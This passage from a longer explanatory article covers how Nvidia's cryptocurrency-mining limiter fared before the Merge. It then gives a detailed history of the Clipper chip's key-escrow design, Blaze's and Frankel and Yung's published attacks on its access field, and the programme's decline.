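| Driver 512.95 | 24 May 2022 | 453 | 371 | back to about 50% | Cards whose owners updated | Nvidia |
| End of Ethereum mining | 15 September 2022 | 567 | 485 | | | Ethereum's developers |

### What the limiter achieved while it held

Ethereum mining continued for 485 days after Nvidia announced the relabelled cards. For the first 89 days, a limited card mined at about half speed. For the next 265 days, it could run at about 70 percent, and for the last 131 days it could run at full speed if its owner kept an old driver. The halving Nvidia had promised therefore lasted less than a fifth of the period.

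Halving mining speed may not have been enough to deter miners in 2021. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) reports the prices of unused cards on the resale site StockX from June to September 2021. The RTX 3080 sold for an average of $1,661, compared with a list price of $699, and the RTX 3060 Ti sold for an average of $1,027, compared with a list price of $399. In Wilson's model, competition among miners pushes a card's price up to what the card will earn them, so the price is proportional to its hash rate. Halving the hash rate would then lower the price to about $830 for the RTX 3080 and $513 for the RTX 3060 Ti, which are both still above list price.

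This rough calculation leaves out electricity and assumes that the cards on StockX were mostly unrestricted and that miners set their prices. But it suggests that a miner who could find a limited card at its list price that summer still had good reason to buy it, and a stronger reason if the card ran at 70 percent of full speed.

Miners gave PCMag much the same account in early 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*. Tim Tarshis had bought nearly 30 limited RTX 3060s because more of them were available, and had since raised them to 70–74 percent of full speed. Another miner, Sev, bought limited cards because resellers had taken the unrestricted ones, and used them to mine a different currency. NiceHash told PCMag that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all".

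NiceHash made its money from miners, so its remark deserves little weight, and interviews with active miners could not show how many other people had stayed away. Sev's account even suggests that the limiter had some effect. If resellers took the unrestricted cards first, they presumably expected miners to pay more for them. TechPowerUp had predicted in May 2021 that the market would split, with unrestricted cards selling to miners at inflated prices and limited cards eventually selling to everyone else near list price. In early 2022, PC Gamer saw little sign that limited cards were approaching list price.

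No study appears to have isolated the limiter's effect on prices or on miners' purchases. An obvious test would be to compare Nvidia cards that had the limiter with cards from its competitor AMD, which did not, before and after May 2021. *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market* (Torres-González, 2025) followed one AMD card, the RX 6700 XT, from April 2021 to April 2022, but included no Nvidia card. Over the long run, a 1 percent rise in Ethereum's price was associated with a rise in the AMD card's price of about 0.3 percent in the United States and Germany, and 0.6 percent in Japan. Wilson left out the RTX 3070 Ti and RTX 3080 Ti, which had the limiter from the start, partly because they had only just gone on sale.

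Wilson found that between June and September 2021, a 1 percent rise in Ethereum's price was associated with a 0.22 percent rise in the price of an RTX 3080. When he extended the data to December, the figure fell to 0.15 percent, and the link disappeared for the RTX 3060 Ti. He attributed this to the approaching end of Ethereum mining. Another possible explanation, which he does not discuss, is that more of the cards on sale by then had the limiter, making them less attractive to miners. In either case, Ethereum's price explained less than a tenth of the daily movement in card prices.

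China also banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, during the same period. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) estimates that the ban cut the country's total electricity use by 0.59 percent, so it must have shut down or displaced a great deal of equipment. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company did not know what share of its gaming cards went to miners, according to ForkLog. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10 percent of all graphics chips produced between October 2020 and March 2022. The estimate does not separate the months with the limiter from those without it.

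The limiter probably had less effect on how many cards miners bought than on which ones they preferred and how much they would pay. Shilov similarly wrote in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* that it "somewhat limited the appeal" of the cards, even though miners soon got around it.

### The end of Ethereum mining

On 15 September 2022, 131 days after NiceHash's announcement, Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake, a system in which holders of the currency deposit some of it in return for a role in approving new blocks. The change, known as the Merge, had been planned for years. In December 2021 the Ethereum Foundation was still projecting it for the first half of 2022, so people buying cards for mining could foresee that the cards might not earn money for long.

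The full unlock therefore came too late to make limited cards a good purchase. In May 2022 an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day at full speed, and Tom's Hardware calculated that it would need nearly a year to pay for itself. At that rate, a card bought on the day of the unlock would have earned about $460 before mining ended. Ethereum's price had fallen to half its peak, according to Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, and card prices had been falling since at least January. The unlock mostly benefited people who already owned limited cards. Because the market was already falling, we cannot tell from prices after May how much effect the limiter had.

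Kiffer and colleagues measured where Ethereum's miners went after the Merge. A week before it, the network was running at about 874 million MH/s, equivalent to about nine million RTX 3080s at full speed. At the peak, at least 41 percent of that computing power moved to other currencies. More than five months later, at least 12 percent was still mining, although the reward for the same amount of calculation had fallen by almost 90 percent. Some miners wrote on discussion forums that they were speculating on future prices or using the heat. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, moved their graphics cards to AI and other high-performance computing, and both reported major losses.

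Nvidia then appears to have dropped the limiter. TechPowerUp reported that a Reddit user got 112 MH/s from an RTX 3080 Ti with an ordinary mining program on Nvidia's driver 522.25. Nvidia did not mention the change in the driver's release notes. Shilov thought it made sense for Nvidia to switch off a feature that no longer had a purpose, while TechPowerUp suspected that Nvidia wanted to clear its stock of RTX 30-series cards.

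## How was the Clipper chip meant to guarantee government access?

In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced the Telephone Security Device, or TSD-3600, which would have made it pointless to wiretap its users' calls. It plugged in between a telephone's handset and base, digitized speech, and encrypted it with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the US government had published for general use. A DES key is 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, judged that nobody could feasibly have listened in with the technology of the time. According to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023), AT&T first offered the device to business executives at $1,295.

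Secure telephones already existed, but the model US agencies commonly used cost about twice as much. In July 1993, the White House aide John Podesta explained the government's worry in written answers to a digital privacy campaign group. He wrote that police had met very little encryption until then, mostly because it was expensive and awkward to use. The government could have tried to get better at breaking it, but he expected that to cost a lot and doubted that it would work during a call. The alternative was key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the keys needed to read encrypted messages.

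Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) drew up the escrow system in a hurry after the government learned of AT&T's plans. But Podesta wrote that the company Mykotronx won the contract for the chip's logic design in late 1991, before AT&T announced its device, which suggests that the work began earlier than Blaze recalls. AT&T's product was probably not the reason the government developed the chip, but it gave the government a deadline and a first customer.

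In *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600 During Phase II*, a partly censored FBI memo dated December 23, 1992, an official named J. R. Davis urged the bureau's director to make "one last effort" to get the outgoing Bush administration's approval. Davis wanted to ask AT&T to put Clipper into the second phase of production, due to begin in February 1993. He also feared that news of an "exploitable" chip might get out before the Clinton administration had approved the plan, and that the new officials would then disavow it.

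### The offer of April 1993

President Clinton signed a directive on 15 April 1993, and the White House announced the chip the next day. According to the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the directive told the Attorney General to ask manufacturers to install the chip in communications equipment, but did not require them to. AT&T agreed at once, promising to use the chip in all its secure telephone products except those for government customers with classified secrets (*AT&T Press Release on Clipper*, passed on by Banisar, 1993).

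The government had made that decision easier by offering to buy the devices. FBI director Sessions (1993) described a plan to buy 9,000 of them at about $1,000 each, probably with money from the Justice Department's asset forfeiture fund. AT&T recalled the DES models and replaced them with a version containing Clipper.

Other manufacturers had two reasons to consider the chip. Its cipher was stronger than DES, and the chip promised to make foreign sales easier. American law let companies sell any encryption at home but treated it as a munition when they exported it, so they needed a licence from the State Department. Blaze calls this restriction the stick and exportable strong encryption the carrot. At first, the White House promised only to consider licences case by case, for American companies protecting their own communications abroad. By September 1994, according to Denning and Smid's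 *Key Escrowing Today* (1994), products with the chip could go to most foreign users after an initial review.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the federal government, made the design an official standard in February 1994. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), also known as FIPS 185, covered telephone calls, faxes and computer data sent over telephone lines. Federal agencies and private companies could choose whether to use it. The standard referred to the cipher and the escrow method without describing either, so an engineer could not have built a chip from it.

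### The secret cipher and the chips

The Clipper chip encrypted data with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA began designing in 1985, according to a fact sheet, *Clipper Chip Technology*. Like DES, Skipjack encrypts data in 64-bit blocks and uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Its keys are 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES, so it has about 16.8 million times as many possible keys.

The NSA kept Skipjack secret until 1998. The main reason, according to Podesta, was that if the cipher were published, anyone could build the government's strong encryption into a product without the escrow feature that let the government read it. Secrecy made it harder for buyers to trust the cipher, so the government invited five outside experts to examine it. They found no significant risk that it contained a hidden weakness or that any known method could break it. One of the five, the Georgetown University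 computer scientist Dorothy Denning, later wrote an article about the system with Miles Smid, who managed the escrow programme at NIST. Their article is the fullest public account of how the system worked, but neither of them was a detached observer.

Clipper, the simpler of two chips, encrypted and decrypted with Skipjack and produced the government's copy of the key. The second chip, Capstone, did the same and added functions useful for e-mail, such as digital signatures and a way for two computers to agree on a key. The NSA put Capstone on a plug-in card for personal computers, code-named Tessera and then renamed Fortezza. The card mattered later because a programmer could send data straight to the chip and read its output, while AT&T's telephone device had little more than a button for its owner to use.

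### Three keys and one field

When two callers with TSD-3600s pressed the button, their devices exchanged numbers to agree on a session key, the key that encrypts a single call. A police officer recording the line from the first second could not have worked out the key from those numbers. Each device then passed the session key to its Clipper chip, which made a copy for the government.

Each chip sent the copy at the start of the call in a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). Two other keys, each 80 bits long, protected the copy. Mykotronx wrote both into the chip in a secure room. They were a unit key, which was different for every chip, and a family key, which all the chips shared.

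| Part of the LEAF | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit number | 32 bits | The serial number of the chip that made the LEAF |
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | The call's session key, encrypted with that chip's unit key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | A short number by which a receiver could check the LEAF |

The chip then encrypted all 128 bits again with the family key. Someone with only the family key could see which chip had made the LEAF but could not listen to the call, because getting the session key also required that chip's unit key.

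### The two halves of a unit key

No single agency was supposed to hold a unit key. The government split each one between two escrow agents, NIST and a computing division of the Treasury, using an operation called exclusive-or. This compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. With 8 bits in place of 80, a split could look like this:

| | |
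|---|---|
| Unit key | 1011 0010 |
| First half, chosen at random | 0110 1001 |
| Second half, the exclusive-or of the two above | 1101 1011 |

The exclusive-or of the two halves is 1011 0010, the unit key. Either half alone is useless, because each of the 256 possible keys would fit it equally well, given a suitable other half. Cutting the 80-bit key down the middle would have been much weaker, because someone who stole 40 bits would have had only the other 40 to guess, about a trillion possibilities.

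Officers from both agents had to be present when Mykotronx programmed the chips. A workstation produced the unit keys from the two agents' random numbers and their typing. It wrote each key into a chip and saved the encrypted halves on separate floppy disks, which the officers took back to their own safes. Each whole key therefore existed briefly inside one computer, and the officers ran a program to erase it before they left.

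### A lawful wiretap

Denning and Smid describe the procedure as it stood in mid-1994:

1. Investigators obtain legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order. The telephone company sends the suspect's calls to a monitoring site over a leased line.
2. If the calls seem to be encrypted, the investigators pass them through a decrypt processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board. It finds the LEAFs, opens their outer layer with the family key and displays the serial numbers of the two chips.
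3. The investigators send the number of the suspect's chip to both escrow agents and certify that they have authority for the wiretap. A government lawyer has to confirm it.
4. Two officers from each agent take the right disks out of a safe that needs two people to open, and carry them to the monitoring site.
5. The processor decrypts the halves and combines them into the unit key. With that key it recovers the session key from the LEAF and verifies the checksum.
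6. The processor decrypts the call with the session key.

Investigators needed only one unit key to hear both speakers, because both directions of a call used the same session key. Once the disks arrived, investigators could decrypt the calls they had recorded while waiting, then follow new calls almost as they happened. The designers hoped that a later, automated version would take no more than two hours to get from the request to a readable call.

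A unit key would decrypt every recorded call its chip ever made, including calls outside the period of the court order. In the 1994 version, enforcing that period depended on an investigator giving the command to erase the key, and on the escrow agents following up if they received no confirmation. By then the agents had not released a key for a real case. The police had no decrypt processor for the first eight months of chip programming.

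### Why the other caller's chip had to check

A Clipper chip always produced a LEAF but could not ensure that it reached the telephone line. The LEAF first had to pass through the rest of the device or, with a Tessera card, through software on the owner's computer. An owner who controlled that path could discard the LEAF, leaving investigators with a recording of a strongly encrypted call and no copy of the key.

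The designers therefore made the receiving chip enforce the scheme. It would not decrypt anything until it had accepted a valid LEAF for the current session key. Callers who suppressed their own LEAFs could still encrypt their speech, but the other person's chip would not decrypt it. The whole scheme depended on this rule, because nothing else gave the sender a reason to let the LEAF through.

The chip enforced the rule through the initialization vector, a 64-bit starting value. Two chips need this vector to decrypt in step, and it also makes the same speech look different when a chip encrypts it again. The chip accepted the vector only with the LEAF attached, as a single 192-bit value. If the LEAF failed the check, the chip did not load the vector and could not begin decrypting.

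The weak point was that the receiving chip could check very little of the LEAF. Like every chip, it had the family key, so it could decrypt the outer layer and read the three parts inside. The first was the serial number of a chip it knew nothing about. The second was 80 bits that were supposed to be the session key, encrypted with the sender's unit key. The receiving chip did not have that unit key, so it could not decrypt these bits to compare them with the session key it was using, and could not have told them from 80 random bits. Skipjack uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a chip that could check other chips' LEAFs could also have opened them. Giving every chip the unit keys would have put the means of reading everyone's calls inside every telephone device.

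The receiving chip could check only the checksum, which it tested against the session key and initialization vector it already knew. Blaze confirmed this by experiment on a Tessera card, although the method of calculating the checksum was secret. The card rejected a LEAF from an earlier session key, a LEAF with the wrong initialization vector, and every LEAF in which he had changed just one of its 128 bits.

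These checks stopped an owner from leaving out the LEAF, reusing an old one or damaging a good one, but they could not show that the government could recover the key. Only a decrypt processor with the sender's unit key could show that, during a real wiretap. The checksum also had only 16 bits, and its 65,536 possible values were few enough to allow the attack that Blaze described in 1994.

### Clipper and the four jobs

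The Clipper chip was meant to prevent people from encrypting with Skipjack without giving the government a usable copy of the key. This was easier to recognise than mining, which Nvidia had to infer from how a program used the card's memory, because the receiving chip only had to examine one fixed-length field, the LEAF. But the chip checked for a matching checksum, which didn't guarantee that the LEAF contained the session key the government needed. A LEAF that passed the check nearly always contained the key unless someone was deliberately trying to get around the restriction.

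The chip accepted or rejected the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) by a fixed rule. Judges, government lawyers and the escrow agents decided whose calls the government could hear, and the caller's device had no role in this. A caller would not have noticed whether a call was tapped.

Clipper's enforcement was unusual because a caller who wanted to escape it had to get past the chip in the other person's device, whereas a miner had to defeat only his own card. Two callers who were both willing to cheat could evade Clipper more easily, and the government more or less accepted that. Podesta conceded that people intent on avoiding wiretaps could buy other encryption, or encrypt a call once with their own method and again with Clipper. He and the administration expected most people to buy escrowed products anyway, because they would be convenient and secure. Denning and Smid were most concerned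 about a device that could talk to ordinary Clipper users while sending them useless LEAFs.

The designers put most of their visible effort into protecting the chip. NIST's standard required chips that strongly resisted reverse engineering, with keys that the factory could write only once. The government chose VLSI Technology as the manufacturer mainly because it could make such chips. The government kept escrow out of software because, as Podesta noted, software is easy to change. With escrow in hardware, an owner could not install an older or altered version, as miners did with Nvidia's driver, and the manufacturer could not repair a chip it had already sold.

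Extracting a chip's unit key would have exposed only that chip's calls. But the family key, the Skipjack algorithm and the method of making a LEAF were the same in every chip. Denning and Smid acknowledged that anyone who knew all three could build devices that worked with genuine ones but gave the government no access. One successful physical attack could therefore have led to a class break.

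## How was the Clipper chip's key-escrow field defeated, and did that end the chip?

Matt Blaze defeated key escrow in 1994 by sending ordinary commands to a Tessera card and studying its responses, without opening a chip. He found that the card would accept a LEAF, the field meant to give the government the session key, even if it contained no usable key. He described the method in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994), a paper for a computer security conference that November.

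### Blaze's experiments

The NSA gave Blaze the card. As he recalled in 2011, he already had two of AT&T's secure telephones, but to experiment on one he would have had to remove the Clipper chip, work out what each pin did and build a connection to his computer. Then a group from the NSA visited Bell Laboratories to answer questions about escrow. Blaze and his colleague Steve Bellovin asked, half joking, whether they could post a summary online, and the visitors agreed. A week after the summary appeared, the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters, and he came home with prototype cards. The agency asked only that he try them out and perhaps find interesting uses, and it agreed to let him publish his results.

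Blaze wanted to learn how the chip made its owner send the LEAF. He put a card into a reader attached to a Sun workstation and wrote programs that sent data to the chip and recorded what it returned. He used the card's software as delivered and did not try to make it faster. He did not attack the cipher or take the chip apart.

The card rejected every LEAF that Blaze had reused or altered. It also changed the whole LEAF whenever it generated a new initialization vector, or starting value, for the same session key. The starting value should affect only the 16-bit checksum inside the LEAF, so the encryption evidently spread every part of the contents over all 128 bits. An owner therefore could not copy the checksum from a genuine LEAF into a false one, or damage only the encrypted session key.

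An owner could still leave out the LEAF, if the person at the other end cooperated, or guess a LEAF that the other chip would accept. Blaze worked out both methods for building what he called rogue applications, which use the cipher without giving the government usable access.

### Two rogues together

When both ends of a conversation run rogue programs, they have several ways to keep the LEAF from a wiretapper. They could encrypt everything a second time with another cipher, but Blaze saw little point in this because users who trusted the other cipher would not need Skipjack, and a cipher they did not trust would not protect them. It makes more sense to encrypt only the LEAF. Two devices that agree on a key over the line can produce more secret bits than the 80 Skipjack needs, and they could use 128 of the spare bits to encrypt the LEAF. The Tessera card did not let programs read those bits,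 so the two computers would have had to run their own extra key agreement.

They could also send no LEAF at all. The receiver's card can make its own LEAF for the agreed session key, and the receiver's program can load it back into the same card. The card accepts this LEAF because it is genuine, and is then ready to decrypt. Blaze called this LEAF feedback. The difficulty is that the receiver's LEAF comes with a different starting value from the one the sender used.

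How much this matters depends on the mode, which is how the chip links each 64-bit block of a message to the next. In cipher block chaining, a wrong starting value garbles only the first block. The sender can start each message with a dummy block for the receiver to discard, which adds eight bytes.

Output feedback is harder. In this mode the chip encrypts the starting value, then encrypts the result, and so on, and mixes the resulting stream of bits into the message. A wrong starting value ruins the whole stream. A rogue receiver could rebuild it by asking the card to encrypt one block at a time, in a basic mode that needs no starting value. But each request took about 38 milliseconds and gave at most 64 bits, or about 1,700 bits a second. AT&T's telephone needed 4,800 bits a second for speech. Blaze found a method that takes two requests however long the message is, up to the most the card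 could handle at once:

1. The sender encrypts normally and sends the starting value without its LEAF.
2. The receiver's card, loaded with its own starting value and LEAF, encrypts one block of zeros in another mode, cipher feedback. This gives the encrypted form of the receiver's starting value.
3. The receiver combines that result with the sender's starting value by exclusive-or, puts the combination in front of a row of zero blocks, and has the card encrypt them all in cipher feedback, again from its own starting value.
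4. The receiver's part cancels out, so the first block to come out is the sender's starting value, and each later block is the encryption of the one before it. Those later blocks are the sender's stream, which the receiver's computer then removes from the message.

Blaze considered pairs of rogue devices easy to build and very hard to prevent, but a smaller threat to the government's plan, because they could not communicate with ordinary escrow products. A wiretapper would also notice that the LEAF was missing. But if rogue devices greatly outnumbered compliant ones, Blaze noted, their owners would lose little by being unable to communicate with the compliant ones.

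He also considered a rogue device that first sends an invalid LEAF, then sends a valid one only if the other device rejects the first. But this exposes every conversation with a compliant device to wiretapping, and it does not work for e-mail or fax, where the sender cannot wait for an answer.

### One rogue and an honest device

A rogue program that works with compliant devices is more useful, because its owner can call or write to anyone with an escrow product and still keep the government out. Once the session key is settled, the program generates a random 128-bit block and gives it to its own card as if it had come from outside. The card decrypts the block with the family key and checks whether the 16 bits in the checksum's position match the expected value. A random block decrypts to random contents, so they match by chance about once in 65,536 tries. The program repeats this until the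 card accepts a block, then sends that block with the message. The compliant chip at the other end runs the same test and starts decrypting.

An investigator tapping the line would remove the LEAF's outer layer and find a correct checksum, but the serial number and encrypted session key would be random. There are about 4.3 billion possible serial numbers. Even if Mykotronx had programmed a million chips, only about one random number in 4,300 would belong to a real chip, so the escrow agents would almost always have no key to release. The investigator would probably realise that someone had tampered with the LEAF but could not read the message.

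Blaze's set-up took about 38 milliseconds to generate a block, send it to the card and get the result. A search takes 65,536 tries on average, or about 42 minutes. The time varies because every try has the same chance of success: half of all searches would finish within about 29 minutes, and one in ten would take more than an hour and a half. Using several cards at once divides the average time by the number of cards. The table shows the same calculation for the checksum as built and for a 32-bit checksum, which Blaze suggested as a repair.

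| Checksum | Cards searching | Average time | Half of searches finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 | 42 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 16 bits | 60 | 42 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 32 bits | 1 | 5.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 32 bits | 1,000 | 1.9 days | 1.3 days |

Blaze's draft of May 1994 put the average time for the attack at 28 minutes. *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, a summary that Bellovin (1994) posted with Blaze's permission, suggests that this figure came from 32,768 tries at about 50 milliseconds each. The correct average is 65,536 tries, twice as many, because the blocks are random and a failed try doesn't rule anything out. Half would be right if each failure eliminated one possibility, as when a thief works through every combination on a lock.

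A well-known shortcut for this kind of search is to collect many session keys and blocks and look for any pair that matches, which would have cut the work to about 256 tries. It doesn't work here because the searcher would have to read the checksums to compare them, and the family key hides them. The only way Blaze found to speed up the search was to use more cards.

He then tested the attack in a program he had written for storing encrypted files. Saving a file took 30 to 50 minutes longer, but the search ran in the background, so the user could keep working. Apart from the delay, the rogue version behaved exactly like the legitimate one. In e-mail the search would delay delivery, though a sender with few correspondents could prepare session keys and matching blocks in advance.

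The attack was impractical for live telephone calls. Both telephones contribute to the session key when a call starts, so the caller cannot search beforehand and would have to delay the conversation by about 42 minutes. The slow connection to the card caused this delay as much as the checksum did. Blaze thought that a program with more direct access to a chip might search several orders of magnitude faster, and a search a thousand times faster would take about two and a half seconds. But he expected manufacturers to sell loose chips only to makers of approved products, which would confine the attack to the cards.

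Blaze worked with a prototype and called his measurements a proof of concept. No widely used program for the cards existed yet for him to attack. His methods removed the government's access without making encrypted messages any easier for outsiders to read.

The idea of guessing the checksum was already public. Blaze credited Ken Shirriff, who had raised it, apparently independently, in the online discussion group sci.crypt on 27 January 1994, shortly before NIST made the design an official standard. Anyone could have had the idea without a card, since the government had disclosed that the checksum had 16 bits. Blaze's experiments showed that guessing worked on a real device and how long it took.

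### The government's reply

Blaze sent his paper to his contacts at the NSA, who he said were "extremely good natured about it". Someone he never identified then passed a copy to the New York Times, which reported the discovery on its front page on 2 June 1994 (Markoff, 1994, *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*). The NSA did not dispute that the flaw existed.

NIST replied the same day with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which said that users' privacy was intact and that the technique was too slow for telephone calls. NIST argued that people who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. It added that the designers had known a user could nullify the LEAF with "substantial time and trouble" and had accepted the risk.

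Two weeks later, in its *Technical Fact Sheet on Blaze Report and Key Escrow Encryption*, NIST (1994) explained why the checksum had only 16 bits. Communications engineers worried that devices would be unreliable on noisy lines if the LEAF had to arrive without a single error. Industry at first opposed any checksum, but eventually agreed to one if the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits. The designers had first planned 25 bits for the serial number, but raised this to 32 so that several manufacturers could each have their own range, which left 16 for the checksum. NIST said that the designers had "fully understood" attacks like Blaze's from the start, and that the NSA had already added safeguards to the production version of the Tessera card.

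This explanation is believable because the numbers add up and a 128-bit limit does force a choice of this kind. But we have only the agencies' word that the designers foresaw the attack. An unnamed NSA source quoted in CyberWire Dispatch's *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994) was less composed, calling the paper "a major embarrassment for the program" but saying that the damage was containable and there would be a fix.

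AT&T's spokesman told the same newsletter that the problem did not affect Clipper telephones, because their users could not access the LEAF. That was true of an unmodified telephone. But the government was also promoting the Tessera card for e-mail and files, where a delay of 42 minutes mattered much less. NIST's defence of the 16 bits applied only to what it called the first intended application, the telephone.

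The government's argument about simpler alternatives also weakened its case for the chip. If criminals could easily use other encryption, Blaze's attack did little extra harm, but the chip would not have caught those criminals anyway. The government's best argument was that most criminals would be careless. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, told Markoff that people who wanted to get around Clipper could, but that the government was counting on most criminals not to bother. He gave the example of Oliver North, a Reagan administration aide who was intelligent and security-conscious but overlooked the backup tapes of his e-mail, which investigators later obtained. Dorothy Denning, who had reviewed Skipjack for the government, also told Markoff that the flaw did not undermine the chip.

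Blaze answered this sort of reasoning by arguing that criminals would not need to understand the attack. With a Tessera card, a rogue system needed little more than changed software on the owner's own computer. Building it took some expertise, but installing it would take little or none, and he imagined people distributing patches over the internet. He expected a demonstration to turn into a tool quickly, and pointed to pirate cable-television decoders and copied PC software, where ways around the controls had soon emerged.

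### Possible repairs

Blaze went through the ways in which the government could repair the system, and each had a cost.

| Change | Effect on rogues | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A card refuses LEAFs that it made itself | Stops LEAF feedback, unless the receiver uses two cards | Storing files becomes difficult, since the same card may have to encrypt and decrypt them |
| Each check takes two seconds | The average search on one card rises to about 36 hours | Honest conversations take noticeably longer to start |
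| A card stops working after a certain number of bad LEAFs | Guessing uses up many cards | An outsider can disable someone's card by sending it bad LEAFs |
| The LEAF grows to 192 bits, with the extra 64 in the checksum | Guessing becomes hopeless | Manufacturers probably have to redesign the chips, protocols and programs |
| The checksum takes 16 bits from the encrypted session key | The average search on one card rises to about five years | Investigators have to search for the missing 16 bits, probably in a few seconds |
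| Only trusted users get the devices | Fewer people can build rogues | The government gives up its aim of making the system widely available |

Blaze called the longer checksum the more robust solution. Borrowing bits from the session key, an idea that came out of discussions with Bellovin, looks like the least disruptive version because the LEAF stays the same size. Even then, an attacker with 1,000 cards could forge one LEAF about every two days. Neither version would hinder two cooperating rogues. Blaze doubted that any design could resist every kind of abuse and still be generally useful.

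NIST did not say what the NSA had added to the production cards. One response under discussion was to have each card count bad LEAFs and shut down at a limit. With a limit of 100, for example, a rogue user would have about one chance in 655 of finding a usable block before a card shut down, and would expect to ruin hundreds of cards for each message. But an enemy could disable an honest person's card by sending it 100 bad LEAFs, which would take less than four seconds at 38 milliseconds a check. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung (1995) concluded that such a card might be unsuitable for sensitive uses that need constant service, including ambulance and police services, which they considered an important case.

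### Attacks that a longer checksum would not stop

The cryptographers Yair Frankel and Moti Yung also found attacks that did not depend on guessing. They used a circuit board, built at the laboratories of the telephone company GTE, that contained an MYK-78T, the type of Clipper chip in AT&T's telephone. This gave them the direct access to a chip that Blaze had expected few people to get.

Frankel and Yung called their main attack squeezing, because it extracts an honest person's LEAF from one conversation and uses it in another. In their test, chip A made a starting value and a LEAF for a session key that chip B also had. The attacker wanted to encrypt a different message with chip B but send it with A's LEAF. Chip B always generated its own starting value when encrypting, so it could not produce a message that matched A's LEAF. But it accepted A's starting value when decrypting, as any receiving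 chip had to. They put B into decryption mode, loaded A's starting value and LEAF, and fed it zeros. B output the stream of bits that A would have used, which they combined with their own message. B then decrypted the result as a valid message from A.

A squeezed LEAF contains the real session key, so the government could still read the message. But it would first have to ask the escrow agents for the unit key of chip A. That chip's owner had nothing to do with the conversation, and the key would also decrypt the owner's own calls. Frankel and Yung imagined a criminal organisation running a paid telephone line, collecting its callers' LEAFs and attaching them to its own calls. A guilty person might also claim that someone else had used their LEAF, or point to a LEAF as an alibi.

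Squeezing is easiest when the attacker can choose the session key. If both telephones contribute to the key, as AT&T's did, the attacker needs an accomplice at the other end, and both need to handle the key and the LEAF outside the sealed chip. AT&T's customers could not do that without modifying their telephones, so the company's defence of its product was still largely correct.

Frankel and Yung also strengthened Blaze's scheme for two rogues, in a variation they called self-squeezing. The two callers derive a second key from their session key, using a calculation that can't be reversed. Each sends a LEAF made for the second key but encrypts the conversation with the session key. Before decrypting, the receiver replaces the LEAF that arrived with one made for the session key. Investigators would find a genuine chip number and a correct checksum, but the key they recovered would not decrypt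 the conversation. The callers could claim that they had only been testing their devices.

The method works during a live call. Neither a longer checksum nor a counter for bad LEAFs stops it, because every LEAF it uses is genuine. Frankel and Yung thought chips could prevent ordinary squeezing by calculating each session key from the identities of the two devices. Preventing self-squeezing would also require the chips to authenticate the messages, which Frankel and Yung considered burdensome.

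They also described an evasion that needs no programming. If the government sold the devices cheaply to make them popular, a criminal could buy a set and switch between them. Investigators would need a separate unit key for each device, and the delay in getting the keys could make it very hard to listen to calls as they happened.

None of these attacks required the family key or the Skipjack cipher, the secrets that the chips' tamper resistance protected.

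### Why the programme ended

Nobody seems to have reported anyone using these attacks outside a laboratory. That is weak evidence of how well the restriction would have held, because hardly anyone used the products. Blaze found no deployed card programs to attack in August 1994, and the only telephone with the chip sold badly.

AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the chip, and the government was its only major customer. According to Blaze's caption for his photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, most of the units the government bought lay unopened in storage for over ten years. The devices were expensive, and both parties to a call needed one. AT&T also sold two models with weaker ciphers and no escrow. It later added a model that had a Clipper chip but switched to a weaker cipher when connected to either of those. AT&T eventually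 sold the division that made the devices.

Blaze's attack is a poor explanation for the lack of private buyers, because it did not help anyone eavesdrop on them, and customers who disliked the government's access would have had some reason to welcome it. According to Markoff's June 1994 story, industry executives were already raising other objections. They distrusted the secret cipher and feared that officials or hackers might abuse the government's access. They also feared that foreign customers would avoid equipment whose keys were in Washington. Some suspected that a voluntary standard for federal agencies would later become compulsory for everyone.

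Encryption software was the other difficulty. By the 1990s an ordinary computer could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, whereas escrow depended on a special chip. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, attributes Clipper's early death to the spread of three publicly available encryption packages, PGP, Nautilus and PGPfone. These programs gave people who cared about privacy an alternative without escrow, but they are probably not the full explanation, since many telephone users had no wish to run encryption on a computer.

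Blaze wrote in 2011 that his paper may have hastened the end, but that escrow would probably have failed even with a more secure LEAF, because a growing database of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target for thieves and the market would never have accepted hardware that made something cheap expensive again. He was not a neutral judge, since he had opposed the scheme from the start, but one might expect him to exaggerate the effect of his own discovery, and he instead played it down.

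The government kept trying for several years after 1994, moving towards schemes it called "key recovery", which did not need a Clipper chip. Businesses also had a use for such schemes, since a company may need to read files whose keys an employee has lost. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* argued that the government's demands for covert access, quick access to the plain text and use by practically everyone went far beyond what businesses wanted, and would add substantially to the costs and risks.

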